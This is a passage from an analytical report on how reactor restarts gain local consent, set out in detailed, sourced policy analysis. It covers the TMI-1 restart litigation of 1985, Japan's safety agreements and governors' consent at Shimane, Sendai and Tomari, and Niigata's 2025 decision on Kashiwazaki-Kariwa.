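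The opponents also relied on section 189(a) of the Atomic Energy Act, which entitles people whose interests are affected to a hearing when the NRC amends a licence. They argued that the 155 restart conditions amounted to an amendment. The court held that section 189(a) did not apply, because lifting the shutdown order gave the company no more authority than it had held on 1 July 1979, the day before the order.

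The opponents asked the full court to rehear the case, but it refused by ten votes to two, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Power Plant Restart OKd*. The court left the stay in place until the following Wednesday so that the opponents could go to the Supreme Court. On 2 October the Supreme Court declined to extend the stay, though Justice William Brennan would have extended it, according to the order in *Three Mile Island Alert, Inc. v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1985).

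GPU Nuclear restarted TMI-1 that month. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1985) reported that the reactor was running at 75% of full power by the start of December and that a generator fault had shut it down for about 12 hours. The lawsuits had delayed the restart by about four months, and the courts added no safety conditions. At the company's estimate of $6.7 million a month, the delay cost its customers about $27 million.

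### The same reactor as the Crane Clean Energy Center

TMI-1 closed in 2019 for economic reasons. Its owner, Constellation Energy, wants to reopen it as the Crane Clean Energy Center. According to Thompson's *‘Do it right, do it safe’ outweighs ‘don’t do it’* (2025), Microsoft has agreed to buy the equivalent of the plant's entire output for 20 years, which would make Constellation's planned $1.6 billion investment profitable. In March 2025, PSATS, an association of Pennsylvania township officials, described the plant as on track to reopen by 2028 (*46 Years Ago Today and A Rebirth in the Making*).

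The NRC again makes the final federal decision. In 1985, GPU Nuclear still held an operating licence, and the commissioners only had to lift their order. Once an owner permanently closes a reactor and removes its fuel, the licence no longer allows the reactor to run. Constellation therefore needs the NRC to amend its licence, and people affected can request a hearing under section 189(a), which did not help opponents in 1985. Thompson expected formal hearings over the two years after July 2025. The NRC also planned about 7,500 hours of inspections and reviews of the company's plans. Erin Carfang, who co-chairs the NRC panel overseeing the work, promised that the agency's inspectors would not "accept just paperwork".

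The NRC held its first public meeting on the project on 31 July 2025, at Penn State Harrisburg, and chose speakers by lottery. Some residents questioned whether people could evacuate quickly from a growing region, and whether the NRC could monitor the plant closely when it had many vacancies and the president wanted less regulation. Others welcomed the return of jobs and low-carbon power. Thompson concluded that widespread local opposition to nuclear power seemed to be over, leaving a well-informed minority determined to hold the plant to high standards. One meeting is weaker evidence of local opinion than the 60,000 votes of 1982, especially since supporters had organised a rally outside.

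Pennsylvania's politicians have changed sides more clearly. Even Three Mile Island Alert's *The case against restarting Three Mile Island's Unit-1* acknowledged that Governor Josh Shapiro and many state legislators were enthusiastic about the restart. Shapiro has no more authority over the reactor's safety approval than Thornburgh had.

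## Local consent in Japan

Japan's governors, like Dick Thornburgh in Pennsylvania, have no legal authority over reactor safety, which only the national government regulates. Yet power companies ask governors and mayors for consent before restarting a reactor, and they wait for the answer even after the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) has approved the plant.

### How the custom came to bind

Local consent is usually based on a safety agreement between a power company and the prefecture and municipalities around its plant. According to ATOMICA (2011), an online encyclopedia of nuclear energy, local governments wanted these agreements because the law requires them to respond to a nuclear disaster but gives them no power to demand precautions from the company. Under a typical agreement, they can monitor radiation alongside the company, be told promptly of anything abnormal, enter the site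 and ask for safety measures. The company also promises to obtain their consent before it builds or alters a reactor.

Fukushima Prefecture and TEPCO signed the first safety agreement in 1969, mainly to arrange for measuring radioactivity and warm waste water, according to *安全協定について*, a report by a study group of municipalities in Niigata. By the time of the Fukushima accident, the local governments hosting Japan's 17 plants all had such agreements. Some go beyond the law, such as Ibaraki Prefecture's, which requires companies to aim for radioactive releases below the legal limits.

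These pacts were not well suited to restarts at first. The study group found no clause in Niigata's agreement about restarting a reactor after a routine inspection. When it asked the national regulator, the prefecture and TEPCO about the basis for local approval of such restarts, they cited "social judgment" rather than any law or agreement.

The consent clauses became more relevant after the 2013 safety standards, because companies had to alter their reactors to meet the standards. Kyushu Electric began consulting Kagoshima Prefecture and the host city under its safety agreement on the day it applied to the NRA for the Sendai reactors, according to the NRA's table of consent dates. At Takahama, the agreement requires Kansai Electric to get prior consent from Fukui Prefecture and the town.

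Companies sought local consent before these clauses existed. Nakazawa and Tatsumi (2021), in *Disagreeing with ‘local agreement’*, trace the practice to the construction years, when a company needed the governor's consent to build a reactor and the agreement of fishing cooperatives with rights in nearby waters. Mayors had no legal authority, but the safety agreements helped them act as powerful veto players. The Japan Atomic Industrial Forum likewise attributes Kyushu Electric's efforts to win consent at its Genkai plant to the circumstances in which the company built it. Local governments were using the agreements to delay reactors well before Fukushima, as Sugawara, Inamura and colleagues (2009) complained in *安全協定にみる自治体と事業者との関係の変遷*.

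Each time the NRA approves a reactor, the national government reinforces the custom by having the industry minister write to the governor to ask for "understanding" of the restart policy. The minister does not need the governor's permission, but the government would find it awkward to ignore a refusal after asking for support.

It is less clear whether a court would enforce a consent clause, and some people regard the safety agreements as gentlemen's agreements. According to *東海第二原発・新安全協定の法的効力についての意見書*, a 2018 opinion by lawyers for the municipal workers' union Jichiroren, a vice-president of Japan Atomic Power said that municipalities near its Tokai 2 reactor had "no veto", then withdrew the remark. He or she may have been right about the law, but the company evidently did not want a dispute with the municipalities.

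### From the minister's letter to the governor's answer

The steps are much the same from one prefecture to the next, although the pace varies.

| Step | Sendai 1 and 2 | Shimane 2 | Tomari 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRA's first approval | 10 September 2014 | 15 September 2021 | July 2025 |
| Minister's request | 12 September 2014 | September 2021 | August 2025 |
| Host municipality agrees | 28 October 2014 | 15 February 2022 | before the governor |
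| Prefectural assembly | 7 November 2014 | 26 May 2022 | debate before the governor's decision |
| Governor agrees | 7 November 2014 | 2 June 2022 | 10 December 2025 |
| Time from approval to consent | 58 days | about 8½ months | more than 4 months |

Shimane 2 is in Matsue, the capital of Shimane Prefecture in western Japan, about nine kilometres from the prefectural government offices. About 460,000 people in six cities live within 30 kilometres of the reactor, according to Nuclear Engineering International. After the minister's request, national officials explained the safety review, the evacuation plan and energy policy to the prefecture's expert advisers, to a safety council that included residents' groups, and at public meetings in seven places.

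A prefecture's expert panel checks the NRA's review but does not repeat it. The panel set up by neighbouring Tottori Prefecture held 12 full meetings, eight working-group meetings and three site visits between 2013 and September 2021, according to the prefecture's *島根原子力発電所２号機の安全対策*. It examined earthquake faults, tsunami defences, emergency equipment and the measures against contaminated water that Chugoku Electric, the operator, had taken at Tottori's request. Those measures went beyond the national standards, so the extra check had some practical use. But the panel worked largely from what the company and the NRA told it, and would have had little chance of catching a fraud like the one at Hamaoka.

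Few residents took part directly. Tottori and its cities held five public meetings on the reactor in autumn 2021, and 245 people came.

Shimane's assembly gave the question to a special committee, which described its work in *島根原子力発電所対策特別委員長報告* (2022). The committee visited the plant and questioned the company and officials from the NRA's secretariat, the Cabinet Office and the energy agency. Some members objected that the committee had held no hearings for residents and should have listened to more experts. They also thought it was too early to decide because the NRA had not yet approved the detailed design or the operating rules.

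The majority replied that the remaining approvals followed from the basic design the NRA had already accepted, and that the reactor could not run without those approvals. It also said that the prefecture's officials had already consulted residents. This second answer is weaker, because the assembly could have contributed most by hearing from its own voters. The committee approved the restart by a show of hands, and the full assembly accepted its report.

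### What a governor weighs

Governor Tatsuya Maruyama announced his consent to the Shimane restart in a long statement, *島根原子力発電所２号機再稼動判断に係る知事コメント* (2022). He accepted the NRA's safety findings, noting that none of the prefecture's advisers had questioned them. He then discussed mainly issues outside the NRA's review.

Much of the statement dealt with evacuation. Residents had asked about traffic jams, blocked roads and people who could not leave without help. Maruyama replied that the police could remotely turn traffic lights green along the escape routes. Every area had alternative routes, and the armed forces could send helicopters or ships if the roads failed. Hospitals and care homes near the plant had shielded rooms where patients could wait. He concluded that the plan would work. A regional council had already called it concrete and reasonable, but Shimane Prefecture had helped write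 the plan and sat on the council, so the governor was partly judging his own government's work.

Maruyama also considered whether people could trust Chugoku Electric, which had a history of misconduct. Opponents in the assembly cited missed inspections and forged records. Maruyama acknowledged the public's unease but relied on the NRA inspectors stationed at the plant, and said the prefecture would use its right to enter the site when necessary. Unlike TEPCO in the NRA's inquiry, Chugoku Electric did not have to pass a separate test of its trustworthiness.

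Chugoku Electric estimated that the plant brought the surrounding region about 22 billion yen a year. About 3,000 people worked there, and more than half lived in the region. The company also expected the restart to save about 40 billion yen a year in fuel. Maruyama argued that the economic harm from keeping the reactor shut was certain, not a matter of probability. That difference matters, but it doesn't settle the question, because a small chance of a very large loss may still be worse than a smaller, certain one. He gave no estimate of the probability or cost of an accident.

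Maruyama said he would prefer a society without nuclear power but called the restart "unavoidable in the present circumstances". The governor of Saga had used almost the same words about Genkai in 2017. JAIF quoted him as saying that the decision had been difficult because the status of a governor's consent was "not clear". Both men took responsibility for the decision, although the law did not assign it to them.

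Consent often comes with conditions. Tottori attached seven, including a promise from Chugoku Electric to report at each later stage of the NRA's review. After an earthquake struck the Noto Peninsula in January 2024, Tottori asked the NRA whether its findings on Shimane 2 still held, and the agency replied that they needed no revision. In October, Tottori sent the company ten further requests. The conditions kept the company and the regulator answering questions for more than two years, though Tottori had no formal means of stopping the reactor if the answers were poor.

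### Is consent bought?

Host communities receive money under three national laws meant to win support for power plants. Nakazawa and Tatsumi write that companies also compensated fishermen and landowners and donated to local governments. Prefectures can also tax nuclear fuel. Shimane used such income for roads, a bridge in Matsue and children's medical care. The prefectural government stood to receive another 500 million yen in state subsidies if Unit 2 restarted, and probably more fuel tax, according to 時事通信's *島根2号機、再稼働同意 議会で丸山知事表明* (2022).

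Critics say that a community dependent on this income cannot freely refuse a restart. The political scientist Daniel Aldrich's research on how the government and companies chose sites supports part of this objection. In *Site Fights*, he measured the strength of civil society, such as unions of fishermen and farmers, in close to 200 Japanese localities. A town or village that had lost 80% of that strength was almost 100 times as likely to be chosen for a nuclear plant as one that had kept it. *Japan's Nuclear Power Plant Siting* describes how the national government also directed programmes at the groups most likely to resist, including fishing cooperatives, local leaders, young people and women. By the time a company asks about a restart, the host community may therefore have had weak opposition and a strong financial interest for decades.

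Host communities also bear the risk. They live closest to the reactor and would probably be among the first to leave after an accident, while much of the electricity goes elsewhere. Paying people to accept a risk on others' behalf need not be corrupt if they know the terms and can refuse. One of Shimane's advisers insisted that officials explain the grants to residents along with the safety findings, and the prefecture did so. Fukui Prefecture is just as open about the bargain, listing lasting welfare for the region as one of the three principles of its nuclear policy, alongside safety and the understanding and consent of residents.

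The restart subsidy was probably not decisive in Shimane. It was 500 million yen, while the company said the plant was worth 22 billion yen a year to the region, so jobs and local business gave the prefecture a much stronger reason to agree. The objection carries more weight when the people who bear the risk are not the ones who receive the money. Tottori's governor, Shinji Hirai, complained to the national government that neighbouring areas had to face the risk of an accident without adequate funds.

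### Who counts as local?

After Fukushima, the emergency-planning zone around each plant grew from about 10 kilometres to about 30. This meant many more municipalities had to prepare for evacuation, but they did not gain a say in restarts. JAIF reported that many of them wanted one.

The dispute broke out over the Ohi restart in the spring of 2012. Support for restarts grew in Fukui's host towns while political leaders in Shiga, Kyoto and Osaka became more opposed, according to The Japan Times' *Debate growing over ‘local’ reactor consent*. The dispute returned in December 2014, when the NRA issued a draft approval for two reactors at Takahama, also in Fukui. Parts of Kyoto and Shiga prefectures lie within 30 kilometres of that plant, The Japan Times noted, and municipalities there had to plan for evacuation. But the consent clause in Takahama's safety agreement covered only Fukui and the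 host town.

A neighbouring local government can have a safety agreement with a plant's operator but no right to refuse consent. At Shimane, Tottori Prefecture and five nearby cities had agreements with Chugoku Electric, but only the hosts, Shimane Prefecture and Matsue, had the right of prior consent, according to 原子力文化 (2022), a nuclear energy magazine. Tottori's governor, Hirai, asked for the same treatment as the hosts. In March 2022 the company promised this in writing, a weaker commitment than an amended agreement. Shimane's governor, Maruyama, consulted all these neighbours anyway and waited for their answers. He also asked the industry ministry to create a formal way for host and neighbouring municipalities to influence restart decisions.

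#### The Tokai 2 pact

On 29 March 2018 Japan Atomic Power signed a new agreement on its Tokai 2 reactor with Ibaraki Prefecture, the host village of Tokai and five nearby cities: Hitachi, Hitachiota, Hitachinaka, Naka and Mito. It was the first in Japan to provide explicitly for prior consent to a restart from municipalities in the 30-kilometre zone as well as from the hosts, giving the five cities the say that Takahama's neighbours had wanted.

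The vice-president's remark about "no veto" came within months of the signing, so the company and the cities may have understood the promise differently. There has not yet been a case where one city refused and the other five municipalities agreed. The reactor's safety works are unfinished, and a district court issued an injunction against it in 2021.

#### Would more voices mean more refusals?

The main practical argument against requiring consent from more municipalities is that somebody will always refuse. At Hamaoka, seven municipalities in the 30-kilometre zone negotiated with Chubu Electric after the Fukushima accident. Nakazawa and Tatsumi write that a restart would be almost impossible if all seven had to agree. The seven signed an agreement in 2016 with no explicit consent clause.

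Neighbouring municipalities elsewhere have sometimes accepted restarts. Of the mayors of the eight cities and towns around Genkai, four opposed the restart and four accepted it, some with conditions. If the restart had required unanimous consent from all eight, any one of the four opponents could have blocked it. World Nuclear News' *Local consent clears way for restart of Onagawa 2* reports that before Miyagi's governor approved restarting Onagawa 2 in 2020, the leaders of most of the prefecture's 35 municipalities agreed to support whatever the two host municipalities decided.

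The old boundaries are hard to defend as based on risk. In *原子力発電所をめぐる地元意思形成のあり方をめぐって*, Nakazawa found that bargaining during construction had determined who counted as local at Hamaoka. One neighbouring town joined the safety agreement because the plant's port was built there, and another because its mayor had played a large part in persuading a hostile fishing cooperative.

The old arrangement also has little public support in Shizuoka, the prefecture where Hamaoka stands. In March and April 2019, Nakazawa and Tatsumi sent a questionnaire to 5,000 people chosen at random from the prefecture's electoral rolls, and 2,052 replied. Only 7% wanted to limit consent to the host city, alone or with its three immediate neighbours. About 37% preferred all 11 municipalities in the 30-kilometre zone, and about half wanted every municipality in the prefecture to agree.

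Only 16% of the people who favoured a restart supported the traditional boundaries for local consent. More than 70% of them also wanted a prefectural referendum, although just 12% expected their side to win. These preferences were therefore not simply a way for opponents to block the reactor. Nearly 80% of all respondents disagreed that a company should restart a reactor on the NRA's approval alone, but they did not generally trust governors, mayors and assemblies to make the decision either. The results come from one prefecture, where people expect a very large earthquake, so they may not represent the whole country.

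Japanese campaigners have sought referendums on reactor restarts like the one three Pennsylvania counties held in 1982. In Shizuoka they collected more than 165,000 signatures in 2012, but the assembly rejected the proposal after members argued that a yes-or-no question was too simple, that nuclear power was a national matter and that the result would not be binding. Assemblies in Niigata, Miyagi and Ibaraki also turned down referendums between 2012 and 2020. Voters therefore have a say mostly through the governors and assembly members they elect.

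### Whose refusal can stop a reactor?

Under the customary sequence, a host mayor, an assembly and a governor each appear to hold a veto. Aldrich and Fraser (2017), in *All Politics is Local*, tested how much power each had in practice, using nearly thirty interviews, five case studies and qualitative comparative analysis.

Researchers use this method when they have too few cases for ordinary statistics. They record whether each case has certain features, such as an opposed governor, a court order or an old reactor, and whether the outcome occurred. They then compare the combinations and use logic to remove features that make no difference. If reactors stayed shut whenever both a governor and a court opposed them, whatever the reactor's age, researchers would drop age from the explanation. The method can show that two obstacles matter only in combination, but adding one case, or judging an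 existing one differently, can change the result.

Aldrich and Fraser found that support or opposition from courts, the regulator and governors mattered more to restarts than the views of town councils and prefectural assemblies, or the reactor's age or size. They argued that restarts stalled through combinations of vetoes and physical conditions, rather than because a single "heroic" governor defeated national policy. Companies did not automatically accept a governor's refusal. *The Fukushima Effect at Home*, an Advanced Science News account of the two researchers' later work, describes the governors' powers as being in a "legal gray zone" and says power companies firmly rebuffed the governors.

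The parties whose consent is sought therefore have less equal power to block a restart than the formal sequence implies. Part of the finding may reflect how seldom host towns object, since it is hard to know whether a refusal would have stopped a restart if local officials always agree. The study was also done when few reactors had completed the process.

Governors have approved restarts at different speeds and for different reasons. Kagoshima's governor took less than two months to approve Sendai. Maruyama took longer over Shimane 2, largely because he waited for neighbours who had no right to refuse. Governor Naomichi Suzuki of Hokkaido approved Tomari 3 about four months after the government's request, once the host village and three nearby municipalities had agreed. He cited stable power, lower carbon emissions and cheaper electricity, according to The Nation's *Hokkaido Governor OKs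 restart of Tomari N-reactor* (2025). Argus Media's *Japan’s Hokkaido approves Tomari nuclear restart* (2025) reported that the plant's operator expected household rates to fall by about 11%.

Suzuki announced the decision two days after a major earthquake off northern Japan. Several hundred opponents gathered on the day of the announcement. Japan Press Weekly, which backs the Communist Party, accused him of ignoring residents and leaving poor evacuation plans unchanged. Suzuki said that deciding for or against a restart was "the responsibility of a politician".

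None of these three decisions was the main cause of delay. Sendai 1 started nine months after its governor agreed. Chugoku Electric expected to be working on Shimane 2 until February 2023, according to World Nuclear News' *First Japanese BWR cleared for restart* (2022). At Tomari, the operator's president said that evaluating the faults under the site had taken more than 11 years, partly because the company lacked specialised knowledge, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulator agrees Japan's Tomari 3 meets safety requirements*. The company still had to build a seawall and did not expect to restart the reactor before 2027. In Niigata, by contrast, TEPCO finished loading fuel into Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 in June 2025 and then had to wait for the governor's consent.

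## Niigata's decision on Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, on the coast of Niigata Prefecture, is the world's largest nuclear plant and sends its electricity to the Tokyo area. The NRA approved Units 6 and 7 in December 2017, but Niigata took another eight years to agree to their restart. Three governors dealt with the plant after the Fukushima accident, and each delayed the decision for a different reason.

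### Three governors

Hirohiko Izumida, who was governor in 2011, refused to discuss a restart until investigators had explained the Fukushima accident. Niigata also had reason to be cautious because a 2007 earthquake had damaged the site and kept its seven reactors offline for up to three years. TEPCO still applied to the NRA in September 2013, so the safety review was well advanced before the prefecture began to consider a restart.

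Ryuichi Yoneyama, a doctor who had never held office, won the election to succeed Izumida on 16 October 2016. He opposed a restart and had the support of the Communists and two other small parties, according to *Niigata Voters Elect Antinuclear Governor in Blow to Abe's Energy Policy* (2016). The local newspaper *Niigata Nippo* had polled voters a week earlier and found 60.9% against a restart and 24.2% for it (reproduced in University of Chicago Center for East Asian Studies, 2016). Yoneyama set up three inquiries, into the causes of the Fukushima accident, its effects on people's health and lives, and how to evacuate safely. He resigned in April 2018, long before they were finished.

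Hideyo Hanazumi won the election that followed by 546,670 votes to 509,568 for Chikako Ikeda, who had campaigned against the restart. CNIC's *Preventing the Restart of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Power Station is Possible!* records that Ikeda led by about 2,000 votes in Kashiwazaki, one of the plant's two host municipalities. Hanazumi had promised to continue the three inquiries and said that the plant could not run without the consent of the prefecture's people, so his victory gave him no mandate to restart it. He later said repeatedly that he would seek the people's judgment on whatever conclusion he reached, and that this meant staking his own position.

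### What the prefecture examined

Officials completed their summary of the three inquiries in September 2023. Separately, the prefecture's technical committee checked 22 aspects of safety at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, drawing on the NRA's review, the findings about Fukushima and TEPCO's security failures. In February 2025, it reported no particular safety problem at present on 18 of them. On the other four, including TEPCO's fitness to run a reactor, it said only that it did not reject the NRA's judgment, according to Niigata Prefecture's outline of the issues, *柏崎刈羽原子力発電所の再稼働問題について*.

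That second formula is weaker. The committee had not itself concluded that TEPCO was fit, and the prefecture relied on the national regulator on the subject that worried residents most.

The prefecture added more on evacuation, which the NRA does not review. It simulated the radiation doses people might receive in an accident. In parts of the zone within about five kilometres of the plant, doses could reach the level at which international standards call for protective action. Everywhere else within 30 kilometres, they stayed below it. Officials concluded that residents could avoid the higher doses because the plan has people in the inner zone leave before any release. That conclusion depends on people getting out in time, and much of the later argument was about roads and snow.

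### The referendum that voters did not get

In March 2024 the industry minister asked Niigata to accept the restart. An earthquake on the Noto Peninsula two months earlier had revived local fears about evacuating during a nuclear accident.

That autumn, campaigners began collecting signatures for a prefectural referendum. They gathered 143,196 valid ones, nearly four times the 36,320 they needed and about 8% of the electorate, according to internal affairs ministry figures. Under Japanese law, such a petition obliges the assembly to consider a proposal but not to adopt it.

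The assembly took up the referendum proposal on 16 April 2025. A special committee heard from experts and rejected it, and on 18 April the full assembly voted down both the proposal and a revised version. Members of the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), the largest group, argued that a restart was too complex for a yes-or-no vote. Supporters replied that a referendum would supplement the work of elected representatives on a matter that deeply affected local people. Some members also objected to the cost, which JAIF put at more than 800 million yen ($5.6 million).

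Referendum proposals elsewhere in Japan had already failed on the argument that the issue was too complex for a yes-or-no vote. The argument has some merit, since voters cannot easily attach conditions to a "yes" on a ballot paper. But the governor also eventually had to answer yes or no, and the assembly could have held a referendum on a conditional agreement he had already negotiated. A referendum would have cost about 440 yen per voter.

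Meanwhile, between November 2024 and February 2025, the national government advertised in six local newspapers and on television, radio and YouTube. It also held briefings in 28 municipalities, which drew 562 people, or about 20 per municipality, according to the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy's *新潟県内における広報事業の効果についての調査結果* (2025). Hanazumi said that briefings so limited in time and place were not enough.

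### The survey of 2025

The prefecture held public hearings, arranged meetings with mayors and commissioned a survey instead of holding a referendum. The survey went by post to 12,000 adults and ran from 3 to 18 September 2025. It sampled half of them from the whole prefecture, and 3,360 of these (56%) gave valid answers. It sampled the other half from the nine municipalities within 30 kilometres of the plant, to get enough responses to report each municipality separately. The analysts weighted the results by age, sex and area.

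The City of Nagaoka (2025), in *柏崎刈羽原子力発電所について*, gave its councillors the prefecture-wide answers to three of the statements that respondents had to judge:

| Statement | Agree or tend to agree | Disagree or tend to disagree |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions for a restart are now in place | 37% | 60% |
| I am worried about TEPCO running the plant | 69% | 30% |
| The plant should not restart whatever measures are taken | 48% | 50% |

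The first and third answers together show that at least one respondent in ten thought it was too early for a restart but did not oppose one permanently. That group could have decided a referendum, and its vote might have depended on what the government and TEPCO did first.

News reports blurred this distinction. Jiji Press' *Many Locals Oppose Kashiwazaki-Kariwa N-Plant Restart* (2025) reported that 45% of people in Nagaoka favoured the restart, but Nagaoka's own figures show that they had only disagreed with the statement that the plant should stay shut whatever measures were taken. Only 34% of Nagaoka's respondents thought the conditions for a restart were in place, and nearly half of that 34% were still worried about TEPCO. World Nuclear News' *Niigata governor consents to restart of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa reactors*, citing the Kyodo news agency, similarly gave the prefecture-wide result as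 50% for and 47% against.

Living closer to the plant did not make people more willing overall to accept a restart. Opponents were a majority in four of the nine nearby municipalities, including Nagaoka and neighbouring Ojiya, where 53% wanted the plant to stay shut regardless. In the prefecture's later online survey of residents of the 30-kilometre zone, 61% thought the conditions for a restart had not been met (Jiji Press, *Over 60 Pct Negative about Restart of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Plant*, 2025).

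Hanazumi was more hopeful. He expected support to grow as the authorities explained more, because people who knew more about the safety and emergency measures were more likely to support a restart, as were people in their 20s and 30s. One assembly member objected that this was a forecast, whereas the survey had measured present opinion. People who already favour nuclear power may also be more inclined to read about safety measures and remember them, in which case informing everyone else would change fewer minds than he hoped. The survey results are consistent with either explanation.

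### Consent on 21 November 2025

Hanazumi announced that Niigata would consent once the national government had responded satisfactorily to seven requests. He cited the two units' successful NRA review, eastern Japan's vulnerable power supply, and electricity prices that were higher there than in the west. He also accepted the government's argument that the country needed low-carbon power for economic growth. He acknowledged that the risk could never be zero, but said he could not block a restart over "vague anxieties or reasons lacking rational basis", as JAIF translated it.

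That phrase fits some fears better than others. Residents who distrusted TEPCO could point to falsified inspection records, a meltdown and a regulatory ban. Hanazumi evidently took their distrust seriously, because one of his seven requests was that the government do more to restore TEPCO's credibility.

The other requests concerned explaining the restart to residents, reassessing safety as new knowledge emerged, and coordinating the emergency services with the private companies that would help in an evacuation. He also wanted faster work on evacuation roads, shelters and snow clearance, and he wanted the national government to take responsibility for dealing with spent fuel, military attack and compensation. His last request was to reform the grants for areas around power plants, which had not kept up with the wider emergency zone.

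### A vote of confidence attached to a budget

Hanazumi put his conclusion to the assembly rather than to the voters. He asked whether it had enough confidence in him to keep him as governor, and had indicated that he would resign if it did not. The question came with a supplementary budget of 31 million yen ($197,000) for restart-related activities, according to Argus Media's *Japan's Niigata assembly backs Tepco's nuclear return* (2025). Much of this was for telling residents about safety and emergency measures. On 22 December 2025 the assembly passed the budget with an attached resolution supporting his staying in office.

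Opposition members had complained during the session that this was not a judgment by the people. The assembly's newsletter (新潟県議会, 2026) summarises their questions and the governor's replies. One member said that the restart had not been an issue at the last elections for governor or assembly, and asked for a referendum or at least an election fought on it. Another accused Hanazumi of deceiving the public, because he had said that seeking the people's judgment was the clearest and weightiest way for a leader to take responsibility. Hanazumi replied that he had staked his office, as promised. He said he had chosen the assembly because it represented the people and could deliberate, and because a popular vote might deepen divisions.

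The critics had the stronger case, although Hanazumi's answer is consistent with how other prefectures handled restarts and he would have lost his job after an adverse vote. He had promised in 2018 that the plant would not run without the people's consent, and the assembly he turned to had refused to ask them only eight months earlier. The question also combined the restart with confidence in the governor, so a member who opposed the restart but thought Hanazumi a good governor could not express both views. He could have let voters decide at no extra expense in the election due when his four-year term ended in mid-2026. By then Unit 6 was already in commercial operation. Hanazumi was still governor in November 2026.

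About 300 people protested outside the assembly on the day of the vote. One of them, Kenichiro Ishiyama, a 77-year-old from Niigata city, was angry that local people would bear the harm from any accident, according to Oelofse's *Japan to restart world's largest nuclear power plant* (2025).

The prefecture sent its seven requests to the government in writing that same day. The government replied the next day, and Hanazumi gave formal consent to the industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa. Hanazumi called it "a heavy and difficult decision", AP reported. The reply came so quickly that the two sides had presumably settled most of the terms beforehand.

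### What TEPCO and the state offered

On 16 October 2025, five weeks before Hanazumi's announcement, TEPCO told the assembly that it would give the prefecture about 100 billion yen ($637 million) over roughly ten years. The money would go towards snow clearance, shelters and new industries, and the prefecture would decide how to spend it. TEPCO also said it was considering scrapping Units 1 and 2. Nearby mayors had asked for fewer reactors on the site.

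The total was about what TEPCO expected to gain from the restart in one year. TEPCO would pay it out of operating revenue, so Niigata would get nothing if the plant stayed shut. When a member asked how residents could track how the money was spent, Hanazumi said that once the restart was decided, the prefecture would consider how to use the money and how to explain its use.

The national government agreed to pay in full for the most urgent evacuation road improvements. It also extended a law that subsidises infrastructure near nuclear plants to cover the whole 30-kilometre zone. In the 2026 financial year, it awarded Niigata about 12 billion yen in power-plant grants.

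Much of this money would make an accident less harmful, so it is hard to dismiss as a bribe. But residents needed passable roads and sound shelters even without a restart, because seven reactors' worth of fuel had been at the plant throughout. Tying TEPCO's contribution to the restart made this protection part of what Niigata received for accepting the risk of an accident.

### One reactor running, one waiting

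TEPCO planned to start Unit 6 on 20 January 2026 but postponed because of a problem with a safety alarm. It withdrew the control rods at 7:02 p.m. on 21 January, according to World Nuclear News' *Tepco restarts Kashiwazaki-Kariwa reactor* (2026), but suspended operation the next morning because of another alarm. TEPCO had hoped to have the reactor in regular service by the end of March, but commercial operation began on 16 April. In October the unit produced slightly more than its rated output, and it was still running in mid-November.

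Late consent may have kept Unit 7 from running before its October 2025 deadline for an anti-terrorism backup facility. TEPCO loaded the unit's fuel in April 2024 but had no local consent to start it. The company removed the fuel in September 2025, and the unit missed the deadline the next month. TEPCO expected to finish the facility in August 2029, but in November 2026 a company official, Takeyuki Inagaki, said the unit's start would slip by more than a year, according to Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026). Unit 7, which Niigata's 2025 consent covers, is therefore unlikely to run before late 2030.

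The prefecture was responsible for only the last part of the eight-year delay, because local consent did not become the main obstacle until 2024. TEPCO was still completing the NRA's approvals in 2020, and the ban over its security failures then kept both units shut until the end of 2023. TEPCO probably lost a year or more of electricity from Unit 7 while it waited for local consent, and about half a year from Unit 6, which had its fuel by June 2025.

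### What changed in eight years

The clearest improvements at the plant came from TEPCO's building work and the NRA's security inspections. Niigata's technical committee reviewed the same issues and published its findings, but its outline does not mention the committee securing any major change to the reactors. The prefecture had more influence outside the plant, where it used its consent to obtain promises and money for evacuation.

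The government reported on those promises on 20 November 2026. The table draws on 日本時事新聞's *柏崎刈羽原発の再稼働で新潟県が確認した7項目、国が進捗を報告 避難路88か所は完了なし* (2026).

| Request | Progress after eleven months |
|---|---|
| Explain the restart | newspaper, station and bus-stop advertisements; monthly attendance at a local residents' forum |
| Keep improving safety | a new assessment of undersea faults did not affect the assumptions for Units 6 and 7 |
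| Coordinate emergency response | guidance on sheltering published; talks between private companies and emergency services not yet begun |
| Roads, snow clearance and shelters | work begun on 24 of about 50 planned shelters; no road project finished |
| Attack, spent fuel and compensation | no-fly zone for drones widened from about 300 metres to 1,000 |
| TEPCO's credibility | monitoring team met twice, the second time for 20 minutes |
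| Reform of grants | no answer on extending the main grant to the whole 30-kilometre zone |

About 416,000 people live within 30 kilometres of the plant. Six main roads lead outwards from it, and the prefecture identified 88 places on the stretches it manages that need work, such as slopes that might collapse and sections too narrow for heavy traffic. By September 2026 construction had begun at seven, while the other 81 were still being surveyed or designed. The prefecture aims to finish 82% by March 2030, four years after Unit 6 entered service. It had already strengthened the bridges against collapse, and the remaining bridge work is meant to reopen them sooner after an earthquake.

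The shelters are for people who lose their homes in an earthquake. Most are school gymnasiums that builders will seal against outside air. Of the 24 under way, 22 were still being designed. The whole area gets heavy snow, so in winter people depend on ploughs run by private companies, both to drive out and to reach a shelter.

In December 2025, a member told the assembly that it was too early to decide on a restart given the state of the evacuation measures. Hanazumi answered that national and local officials had found the plan concrete and reasonable that June, and that drills would improve it. A plan can be workable before every road is widened, but the prefecture gave up its strongest leverage before most of the work had started, and now relies on yearly progress reports. If it had asked for a certain number of roads and shelters first, the government would have had a reason to hurry,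 though TEPCO and its customers would have waited longer.

Public opinion may have softened. About 61% of those polled in 2016 opposed a restart, while 48% ruled one out in 2025. The questions differed too much for an exact comparison, because someone who opposed a restart in 2016 might still have accepted one under better conditions. Distrust of TEPCO remained widespread, and the company has since given people new reasons for it. On 19 November 2026 the prefecture asked TEPCO to look for organisational causes of continuing security lapses at the plant. In one, someone had used a colleague's identity card to leave a controlled area, according to 日本時事新聞's *柏崎刈羽原発で同僚のIDカード使い退域、新潟県が東電に要請 ゲート不具合は2016年頃から* (2026).

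## Court orders against approved reactors in Japan

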